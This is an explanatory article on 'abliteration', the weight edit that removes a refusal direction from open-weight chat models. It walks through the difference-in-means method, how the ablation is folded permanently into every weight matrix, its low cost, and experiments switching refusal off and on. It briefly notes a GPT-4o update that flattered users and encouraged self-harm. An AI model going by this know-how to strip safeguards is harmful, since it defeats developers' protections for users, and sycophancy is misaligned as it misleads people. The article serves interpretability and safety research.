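# Removing refusal from open-weight language models by editing a single direction, and what steering shows about how models represent harm

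## Open-weight chat models, refusal training and the places where a model can be changed

Abliteration is an edit to a language model's weights that removes most of its tendency to refuse requests. It involves finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal, then altering the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. A related technique, activation steering, strengthens or weakens such patterns while the model runs, without changing the weights. Both require access to a model's internals, so most work on them concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, use both techniques to investigate how a model represents harm and whether detecting a harmful request and refusing it are separate processes. Abliteration also matters to developers and regulators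 because it undoes a safeguard on copies of a model that the developer no longer controls.

### What it means to release weights

A language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine this computation. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) compares them to knobs and dials in a machine. Training sets the weights, and the developer decides who gets the file that contains them.

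A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. It can also publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists seven levels of access, from models that only the company can use to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. Open-weight is a looser term than open source. Llama is open-weight, for example, but its licence limits what users may do with it, and Meta does not publish the training code.

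People who have a model's weights can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and they can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. Outside researchers can also study it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

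Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way. This open-weight model is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI published a corrected version.

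The largest models need data-centre hardware, so not everyone who has the file can run it. Smaller models run on personal computers and even phones, helped by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits of precision. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a study of modified models on Hugging Face, describes how this has moved the use of such models onto private machines, where no single provider can enforce a content policy.

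### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and gains most of its knowledge. It can then continue a passage, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them. In post-training, developers teach it to do both by training it on sample conversations and then on people's judgements of its answers.

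In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most prominent method, developers first use those judgements to train a second model to score answers, then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and adjusts the chat model's weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the examples are requests the developer considers harmful, and the preferred answer to these is a refusal. WXXI News describes "legions of workers" who instruct models when and how to say no.

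Post-training adjusts the same weights that do all the model's other work, so the file contains no separate refusal program or list of forbidden topics to delete. Refusal training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. A chat model that refuses to explain something may therefore still have the knowledge to do so, and an edit that suppresses the refusal does not have to teach the model anything.

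Because the model learns from examples when to refuse, it sometimes answers a harmful request and sometimes refuses a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process because of the word "kill". WXXI News reports both kinds of failure, including users' complaints about chatbots refusing innocuous requests. More training data would not settle every case, since people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national responses to biological threats. An answer could serve education and defence or inform an attacker, and it is impossible to tell which from the wording of the question.

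### One prompt on its way through a model

Before a chat model processes a user's message, the software around it puts the message into a chat template, a fixed frame of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The model learned its conversational habits, including refusal, from text in this template, so a wrong template can change its behaviour without any error message. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), which compares edited models with the releases they came from, reports that an outdated template in a community copy of a model silently garbled the prompt. Anyone who compares two copies of a model has to rule out such faults before attributing a difference to the weights.

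The software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model that researchers often use for experiments, the list has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind today's chat models, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "shade" can reflect that the question is about herbs. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately.

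Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one, so that for every token

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output.

The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Later layers can use what an early layer added unless a layer in between cancels it. An activation is the set of values in the residual stream at a given layer for a given piece of text.

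After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position, where the assistant's answer is about to begin, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps "Mint", appends it to the text, and repeats the process. If the request had been harmful, the same process would have produced a refusal, because the activations would have made the opening words of an apology likely instead of "Mint". The activations must therefore differ between the two requests before the first word of the answer appears, so researchers can study refusal by examining them.

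### Concepts as directions

A vector of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. For any direction in that space, a single number measures how far the point lies along it. Much interpretability research rests on the observation that, for certain directions, this number rises and falls with a concept that people can name. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts and behaviours for which researchers have found such directions. This relationship is an empirical regularity, and the same paper is about the limits of treating it as exact.

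The simplest way to find a direction is the difference-in-means method. A researcher runs the model on a set of friendly reviews and a set of hostile ones, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts the hostile average from the friendly one. This largely cancels what the sets have in common and leaves a direction that points from hostile to friendly. The direction also reflects any other average difference between the sets, such as length or subject matter. A label like "the sentiment direction" is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers usually test by pushing activations along the direction and checking whether the sentiment of the output changes as expected.

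Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions without choosing a concept in advance. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many features match something people can name. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) caution in *HyperSteer* that the method yields many steering directions but doesn't guarantee that any particular one works.

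### Prompt, activations, weights

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) lists five places where people have tried to control a trained model: the weights, the prompt, the vectors that represent the input tokens, the activations, and the step that picks each next token. The three that matter for refusal are the prompt, the activations and the weights.

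Anyone who can type to a model can change its prompt. So can a company that builds a product on the model, usually through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's words. Jailbreaking also works through the prompt, by wording a request so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse. Prompt text affects the model only while it remains in the conversation, and a new conversation starts from the same model as before. Sokhansanj writes that providers can patch a jailbreak.

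Changing activations requires control over the computation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, and so does a company that hosts a model, which may give its customers limited control. In the usual form of activation steering, the software adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream as the model processes text. An operator can combine this with ordinary prompting. The weights do not change, so copying them does not copy the steering, and the model behaves as it did before once the operator turns the steering off.

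Anyone who has the weight file can change the weights. The most common way is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning through an API, but the altered weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can withdraw them. Abliteration changes the weights by direct calculation and requires the file. Every copy of the edited model includes the change, which takes effect whenever the model is loaded, without extra software. The person who made the edit can return to the original release if they still have a copy, but the developer cannot reverse the edit on anyone else's machine.

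Refusal training takes place before release, and its results sit in the weights. A downstream safeguard is a protection that someone applies after the weights are released. Several kinds surround the running model:

- a system prompt that tells the model what to decline;
- filters that screen requests on the way in or answers on the way out;
- monitoring of use for signs of misuse, sometimes with checks on who the customer is.

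Developers can also set rules for how a model is used by attaching a licence or an acceptable-use policy. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can write terms of service that let them take down models modified for harmful purposes. Researchers are working on ways to infer which original release a modified model came from.

### From steering vectors to "abliteration"

The idea of changing an output by moving along a direction is older than chat models. Turner and colleagues trace it to 2013 work on word vectors, where addition and subtraction could solve analogies, and to 2016 image generators, where a shift along one direction added a smile to a face. By 2022, researchers had found vectors that steered a language model towards a particular sentence, but they had to search for each new vector by gradient descent, the same step-by-step optimization that trains a model.

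Turner and colleagues computed steering vectors without this search. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the result while the model continued a different prompt. The model then completed a hateful opening with affectionate text. A vector for weddings, at its most effective setting, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that discussed weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Even in these early trials, steering could make text less fluent. When the researchers used it to make OPT, an open model from Meta, less toxic, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but their measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

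Other groups developed similar methods in the same year. One steered models towards truthful answers, and another named the wider approach "representation engineering". By December 2023 "activation steering" was an established term, and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) listed uses as different as making a text more loving and getting a model to recite the capitals of countries.

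In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tied refusal in a range of open chat models to a single direction and showed that a change to the weights could remove it. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) credits them with the mechanism behind the later edits. Hobbyists took up the weight edit, named it "abliteration" and shared the resulting models online. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, explains the name as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". In machine learning, ablation means removing part of a system to find out what that part does, by analogy with surgery. Researchers can switch off their ablation after an experiment, whereas the hobbyists' edit is saved in the model file.

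## Theory: how removing a direction becomes a permanent change to the weights

The temporary ablation researchers use in experiments and the permanent edit hobbyists save to a file perform the same calculation at different points in the model. A little linear algebra with three-entry vectors is enough to show this, although real activations have thousands of entries.

### Finding a direction and measuring along it

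Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference-in-means method to harmful and harmless instructions. The result is the vector

d = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts).

The length of d is the distance between the two averages. Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length one that points in the same direction.

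Suppose the harmful average is (5, 5, 1) and the harmless average is (2, 1, 1). Then d = (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

We find the component of an activation x along r, which is how far x extends in that direction, by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. This is written rᵀx. For r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 3), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.

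### Ablation removes what it finds, addition shifts everything equally

Directional ablation subtracts that component:

x' = x − r rᵀx.

Here rᵀx is a single number, and multiplying r by it gives the part of x that lies along r. In the example that part is 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0), so x' = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The component of x' along r is 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0. The third entry stays at 3 because r has a zero there, and in general ablation preserves the part of x perpendicular to r. Repeating the ablation has no further effect.

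Steering by addition uses a different formula:

x' = x + αr,

where the operator chooses the number α. A positive α pushes activations towards the harmful average, and a negative one pushes them away from it. To make a model refuse harmless requests, Arditi and colleagues added the whole of d, which in the example means α = 5.

The two operations can agree on one activation and disagree on the next:

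| Activation | Component along r | After ablation | After adding −2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 3), component 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 3), component 0 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6, 2), component 0 | (3.8, 3.4, 2), component 5 |

Suppose two activations have components of 2 and 7 along the direction. Ablation subtracts the whole component from each, which leaves both at 0. Addition shifts both by the same amount, so subtracting 2 leaves them at 0 and 5, still 5 apart. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, consider this a weakness of addition. They call a steering method "standardized" if a given setting produces the same degree of a behaviour for every prompt. Addition isn't standardized because the shift doesn't depend on how much of the behaviour is already present.

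Arditi and colleagues ablated r at every token position, after both the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. A single ablation would not be enough because the next part of the model could write the component back into the residual stream.

### The same operation in the weights

The attention part and the feed-forward part of a layer each end in a matrix, W. It turns the part's internal result, t, into the vector Wt, which the part then adds to the residual stream. Ablating r from that output gives

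Wt − r rᵀ(Wt) = (W − r rᵀW)t = W't, where W' = W − r rᵀW.

The middle step only regroups the multiplications. W' depends on W and r but not on the text, so anyone who has both can calculate W' once and store it in place of W. The edit treats each column of W as if it were an activation. If one column of W is (2, 1, 3), the same column of W' is (0.8, −0.6, 3).

This covers one matrix, but the residual stream is a running total of contributions from many. Arditi and colleagues extend the argument step by step. If the stream reaches some part of the model with no component along r, and the edited matrix there adds a vector that has none either, then the sum has none, and the same reasoning applies to the next part. The stream must also start with no component along r, so the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the first vectors, needs the same edit. So do the position vectors that some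 models add to those first vectors, and any output biases, which are constant vectors that some layers add to their results.

When all of these matrices are edited, every activation in the edited model equals the corresponding activation in the unedited model under ablation, for any prompt. If one matrix is left out, r can re-enter the stream and affect later layers, so the edit is no longer equivalent to ablation. The proof also assumes that each matrix adds its output directly to the stream. A model with another operation in between would need a modified proof.

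Because the two methods are equivalent, an experiment that ablates the direction at run time also measures the effect of the weight edit. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats them as interchangeable for this reason, but notes that they correspond to different threats. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of steering, notes that such edits add no computation when the model runs. W' has the same shape as W, so the model performs the same number of multiplications as before.

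Arditi and colleagues made the edit without gradient descent or examples of harmful answers, and they estimated the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5.

Steering by addition is harder to build into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that the weights cannot absorb a constant offset. This is correct for a matrix alone, because a matrix turns a zero input into a zero output, so no W' can add αr to every result. But if the layer has an output bias, adding αr to that bias has the same effect as adding it to the layer's output.

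### Why the change has rank one, and why it lasts

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. The matrix that the edit subtracts, r rᵀW, is the column r multiplied by the row rᵀW. Each of its columns is a multiple of r, so all its outputs lie along a single line and its rank is one. (If W never wrote along r in the first place, there is nothing to subtract.)

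A rank-one change can alter nearly every entry in a matrix, even though relatively few numbers specify it. A square matrix with 1,600 rows has 2.56 million entries, but the change is specified by only 3,200 numbers, 1,600 in r and 1,600 in the row rᵀW. The edited model contains one such change for each edited matrix, all using the same r.

The edit persists in every copy because the model file stores the entries of W' instead of those of W. Nobody can calculate W from the edited file alone. Restoring it would require adding back r rᵀW, but the edit removed that component, and matrices that differ only in that component all produce the same W'. Further training can still change the edited weights.

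### Zero is not necessarily neutral

Ablation sets an activation's component along r to zero. Marshall and colleagues object that this assumes, without justification, that a zero component means refusal is absent. They argue that typical activations often lie far from the origin, the point where every entry is zero, and that most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree.

We can't locate the neutral point from the difference between two means, because subtraction cancels whatever the means share. In the example, adding 10r to both averages would leave d and r unchanged but raise the harmless average's component along r from 2 to 12.

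Even without that shift, the example shows the problem. The activation x = (2, 1, 3) has a component of 2 along r, the same as the harmless average, but ablation still moves the activation by 2.

A linear function of x, such as rᵀx, is zero at the origin. An affine function also has a constant term, so its zero can lie elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues propose measuring refusal from the harmless average, m:

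x' = x − r rᵀx + r rᵀm.

This replaces the component of x along r with that of m. In the example, it leaves (2, 1, 3) unchanged and turns (5, 5, 2) into (2, 1, 2). The full method, affine concept editing, then adds a chosen multiple of d. At a multiple of 0, the average edited activation matches the harmless average along r, and at 1 it matches the harmful average along r. *COSMIC* (2025), a later paper on finding refusal directions, describes this method as a generalization of ablation.

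Marshall and colleagues tested the affine method on ten open-weight models. The clearest case for the constant term came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which processes text through a running state instead of a transformer's attention. Ablation to zero made this model produce nonsense, while the affine method kept its text coherent. They found from the activations that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. Their title is broader than this evidence. Arditi and colleagues had already suppressed refusal in 13 transformer chat models by ablating to zero, so the missing constant does not always matter much. The affine method also did not give full control, because multiples of the refusal direction slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best.

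Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, explain how the baseline can affect ordinary text. They study ablation after the last layer, where only a normalization step and one matrix remain before the model's scores for each possible next token. In that position the effect has an exact form. Apart from an overall scaling that leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, ablation subtracts

(a constant) × (cosine of the angle between x and r) × (a fixed list with one number per token).

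The list determines which tokens gain or lose, and the cosine determines by how much. The edit leaves an activation unchanged only if the activation is perpendicular to r.

Last-layer activations, however, cluster around one shared direction, far from the origin. In the three models where Dang and Ngo measured this, the cosine between the average harmless activation and the average of all activations was between 0.83 and 0.99. If r overlaps with the shared direction, nearly every activation has a sizeable component along r, and ablation changes the scores for harmless text too. Weakening the ablation reduces its effect on harmful and harmless prompts in the same proportion, so it doesn't become more selective.

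One remedy is the offset that Marshall and colleagues use, and another is to remove the shared part from r itself. Even with these remedies, if no direction separates a behaviour's activations from harmless ones by a large component, a rank-one ablation cannot remove the behaviour without also changing how the model processes harmless text. The exact formula applies only to the last layer. When the edit acts throughout the model, later layers transform its effects in ways the formula does not describe.

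### How much information ablation removes

Other research studies what a projection must do to hide a concept from a classifier. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at telling two classes apart if and only if the classes have the same mean. Ablation along the difference-in-means direction makes the means equal. In the example, it moves both the harmful mean (5, 5, 1) and the harmless mean (2, 1, 1) to (0.8, −0.6, 1). The affine version also makes them equal, by moving both to (2, 1, 1), so the condition does not determine which baseline is right.

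*LEACE* uses whichever of these edits changes the activations least on average. This edit subtracts the overall mean before projecting, and it accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction. Gaintseva and colleagues show that plain ablation is the special case in which the mean is zero and the activations vary equally and independently in all directions. The clustered activations that Dang and Ngo measured have a mean far from zero. However, the smallest edit is not always the most useful. In Marshall and colleagues' preliminary experiments on refusal, LEACE failed to improve control and often made it worse.

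The proof also applies only to the activations used to compute the means, whereas Arditi and colleagues took r from one place in the model and removed it everywhere. The line between the harmful and harmless means can be different in other layers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even where the means coincide, nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the proof does not rule out that they still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

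### What the direction stands for

Ablation and the weight edit are equivalent for any vector of length one, including a random one, so their equivalence is not evidence of what r represents. Because r is a difference of means, it may reflect the content of the prompts as well as the refusals. Arditi and colleagues call r the "refusal direction" because of its effect, and acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

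A successful intervention does not resolve this. EleutherAI, a research group, proved that moving an activation along d must raise the value of any linear readout (a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant) that predicts the harmful or harmless label better than a constant guess. It also proved that no other direction offers a better worst-case guarantee. The proof allows for noisy labels and for a model that relies on a different concept that merely correlates with them. This helps explain why difference-in-means works so reliably for steering. It also means that a push along r would move readouts of harm, danger and impending refusal together, so a change in the model's answers cannot show which of them r captured.

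The algebra also does not guarantee that only refusal changes. The edited matrices cannot write along r for any prompt, so any other concept that overlaps with r loses that part of its representation. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) hypothesizes that the standard vector mixes refusal with directions for mathematics, coding and style. In the worked example, if the first entry of an activation tracked how formal a text is, ablation would have lowered that entry from 2 to 0.8. The size of these overlaps has to be measured on a real model.

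## Intervention experiments: switching refusal off and on

Any direction can be ablated with the same algebra, so researchers need an experiment to show that a particular direction controls refusal. In the standard experiment, they remove the direction while a model processes requests it would normally refuse, and add it while the model processes requests it would normally answer. If refusals disappear in the first case and appear in the second, the direction affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

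### Thirteen models, 200 requests

Arditi and colleagues tested switching refusal off and on in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed many candidate difference-in-means vectors and kept the one that performed best in small trials on separate prompts.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested removal on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, disinformation and privacy. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. With the direction ablated, the models refused less often and produced harmful answers. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

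Subtracting the difference-in-means vector worked about as well as ablation on this model, with scores of 1% and 16%, but it disturbed ordinary text more. On the unedited model's own answers to harmless requests, ablation raised the loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, so it pushes the harmless ones well outside their usual range.

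The researchers also added the vector while the models answered 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The models began to refuse these too. Asked to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally mentioned flexibility, strength and reduced back pain. With the vector added, it refused, writing that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful" and that poses can strain the body. It also refused to list present continuous verbs, writing that this would be illegal and unethical.

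Ablation removed Llama 3 8B's tendency to refuse harmful requests without blocking the words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues checked this by asking the edited model to repeat a refusal sentence, which it did.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The removal experiment supports necessity, meaning that the model does not refuse without the direction. The addition experiment supports sufficiency, meaning that adding the direction makes the model refuse even when nothing in the request calls for a refusal.

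The direction was necessary for refusal on the requests tested and in the models as their developers had trained them, but edited Llama 2 models still refused many requests when they ran with their default system prompt. The result also doesn't rule out other directions that control refusal, since removing one of several can be enough to disable it. Geometric studies have since examined this possibility.

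Whether adding the refusal direction is enough to cause refusal depends on the rest of the network. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base models, which had only been pre-trained. The base models' activations also aligned strongly with the direction for harmful prompts and weakly for harmless ones, yet base models do not refuse harmful requests. Refusal training therefore seems to teach the model to respond to a direction that already exists. The comparison involved no intervention, so it can't establish what the direction does in a base model.

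The selection procedure also limits the claim. The researchers kept only directions that suppressed refusal when removed, induced it when added, and had little effect on harmless prompts when removed. They used different prompts for the final tests, so the results are not circular. The experiment shows that such a direction can be found in these 13 models, but it gives little evidence about how often an arbitrary difference in means would behave this way. The researchers describe the paper as an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best one.

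### Why a control need not be a concept

The refusal direction could be the model's representation of harm, which later layers convert into a refusal, or it could carry a decision that some other part of the model has made. Removing and adding the direction would give the same results in either case. In the second case, the direction would be like the wire between a smoke detector and its siren. Cutting the wire silences the alarm and putting a current through it sets the alarm off, so the wire is necessary and sufficient for the noise, but the detector senses the smoke.

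Arditi and colleagues say that the direction's meaning "remains unclear", and the answers they collected don't settle the question. When Gemma 7B called yoga dangerous, the added vector may have made the model represent the request as harmful. Or it may have triggered a refusal, which the model then justified with the kind of reason that usually follows one.

The prompts can't separate the two readings because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also filtered out harmful prompts that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. Telling the two readings apart requires cases in which a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

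The experiments show that intervening on a single direction in a chat model can cause the model to refuse or stop it from refusing. This is enough to explain why the weight edit works, whatever the direction represents.

### How researchers count refusals

All these results depend on deciding which answers are refusals. The simplest method is to search each answer for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used 12 such phrases, along with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, because phrase matching can miss refusals and can also flag answers that aren't refusals.

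For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B answered that there is none and gave evidence that the Earth is round. The phrase search counted this as a non-refusal, although the answer contained nothing harmful. In response to another request, an edited Qwen 72B opened with a standard refusal but then supplied harmful content, and the phrase search counted this as a refusal.

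After ablation, 1% of Llama 3 8B's answers contained a refusal phrase but 15% were safe, so at least 14% neither refused in the usual words nor gave harmful content. Still, the fall in safe answers from 97% to 15% is too large to be explained by a change of wording alone. The safety score is less useful for the addition experiment, because an answer about yoga and a refusal to discuss it are both safe.

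All of these methods first require a definition of refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests refusal on 440 unsafe requests across 44 topics, counts an answer as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. Any other answer is a refusal, including one that begins with "Sure" but gives no help. The flat-Earth answer would be a refusal by this definition.

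Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgements and tested automatic scoring methods against them. They found that models with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such judgements, agreed with people roughly as well as much larger models did. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) cites figures from SORRY-Bench for agreement with human labels: 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for a classifier called WildGuard, and about 0.81 for fine-tuned judges.

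These figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people who each label half of the answers as refusals at random will agree on 50% of them on average. If they instead agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

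Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters agreed on whether an answer was coherent 85.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.24. Almost every answer was coherent, so the raters would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. Kappa for refusal ratings can be low for the same reason when an edited model hardly ever refuses.

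The SORRY-Bench figures also don't apply to every set of answers. Other researchers have compared automatic scores with human labels on different answers and found quite different values. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 answers from 32 models, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used answers to XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe ones that sound alarming.

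| Human labels from | Phrase matching, κ | Classifiers and judges, κ |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, as cited by Young | 0.37 | 0.61 (WildGuard), about 0.81 (fine-tuned judges) |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | 0.80 (the SORRY-Bench judge) |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | 0.93 (WildGuard) |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | not reported | 0.90 (Llama Guard 3), 0.74 to 0.94 (three others) |

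WildGuard looks mediocre on one set and excellent on another. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it measures whether an answer complied, on 97 answers for Llama Guard 3. Human labels also have limits. The two annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, about the same as the best judge's agreement with them.

In the same 200 answers, 93.0% of those that phrase matching flagged were real refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the model had declined indirectly. If this pattern holds more widely, phrase matching is better at showing that an edit has added refusals than that it has removed them. Its accuracy also depends on the kind of request. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reports that phrase matching caught most refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, and differed only slightly from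 human labels on harmful requests.

Edited models may be harder to score than the models researchers used to validate these methods. Young cites a test on six unmodified models in which phrase matching came within 5.5 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge. In a developer's unreviewed report on edited models, phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100, while a model judge found more than 33. Phrase matching did not undercount refusals as consistently in Young's own edited models. On short answers the two methods agreed on average, but their results for individual models differed by a mean of 7 points. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so we can't tell from the study which method was right.

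### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Arditi and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier and warned that their findings might not extend to later ones. Developers have since changed how they train refusal and design models, and the creator of one editing method has claimed that removing a direction increasingly fails on new releases.

Young tested this claim by comparing older and newer releases in five pairs of models. The newer releases were Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025), Olmo 3.1 32B (December 2025), Qwen3.5 4B (February 2026), Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) and Qwen3.8 27B (August 2026). Young edited both models in each pair with several direction-based methods, then used WildGuard to count refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used to make the edits.

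Averaged across those methods, the newer release kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than its predecessor, depending on the pair. Only the 37-point increase, in the OLMo pair, could be distinguished from the variation expected between repeated runs. Measured with a second classifier, that increase was 32 points. When Young reran the same edits on the smallest pair, the remaining refusal changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2.

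The choice of prompts could also reverse a result. On the public prompt sets, the newer Gemma model was less resistant to the edits than the older one. Its apparent increase in resistance came from a set of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled.

The clearest failure to replicate was in Gemma 4 31B. The plain difference-in-means edit barely changed its refusal rate, and refusals fell only when the edit also considerably changed the model's responses to harmless prompts. A method that adjusts the weights without assuming a direction reduced refusals without the same difficulty. The failure is therefore evidence that the estimated direction does not reliably control refusal in this model, not that the model's refusals are secure. Young did not test what caused the failure.

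Part of the resistance in some models may be an artefact of their architecture. In both generations of the Gemma and OLMo models, a normalization step rescales each component's output before it is added to the residual stream, so editing the matrix before that step leaves some of the direction in place. Correcting for this reduced the remaining refusals in all four models, but the gap between the two OLMo releases remained.

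*Not All Refusals Are Equal*, a 2026 study by Hadetskyi and colleagues that Young cites, applied one direction-based method to 24 open models. The type of safety training and the architecture best predicted how susceptible a model was to it, and susceptibility did not follow size.

Young's comparison repeats only the removal experiments from the original study, so it doesn't test whether adding a direction still induces refusal in these models. It also used one response per prompt, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A model that reasons before it answers might refuse during that step, so its results could differ.

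### Languages other than English

A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, described in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), used prompts translated into 14 languages and found that refusal directions transferred between them. A direction found with English prompts is therefore unlikely to represent only the English wording of harmful requests. However, translated prompts keep their subject matter, so the direction could still reflect topic as well as harm.

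Refusal rates can differ between languages even when those languages share a refusal direction. Ifebi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on 385 harmful requests and 385 matched harmless ones in 18 languages, grouped by how much training data exists for each. With plain translations, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the best-resourced group and more than 70% in the two groups with the least data. The team translated the answers back into English before scoring them with WildGuard, so translation errors may have affected the rates.

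To look for a cause, the researchers computed a refusal direction from English prompts as the difference in mean activations between requests the model had refused and requests it had answered. They then measured how far the activations for harmful prompts in each language extended along this direction. In the less-resourced languages, they often fell short of the level associated with refusal, even where a classifier trained on the activations could identify the prompts as harmful.

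This agrees with the removal experiments, where removing the component along the direction stops refusal. But it is a correlation between activations and answers. A test for causation would raise the component for those prompts and check whether the model starts to refuse them while still answering harmless requests in the same language.

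## Geometric studies: one refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues switched refusal off and on in 13 chat models with one direction per model. Later researchers found other directions that also do this, some of them perpendicular to the first. Whether this contradicts the original result depends on whether we count the fewest directions someone must change to make a model stop or start refusing (control) or the distinct patterns inside the model that affect whether it refuses (representation). The first number could be one even if the second is large.

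### Searching for directions by optimization

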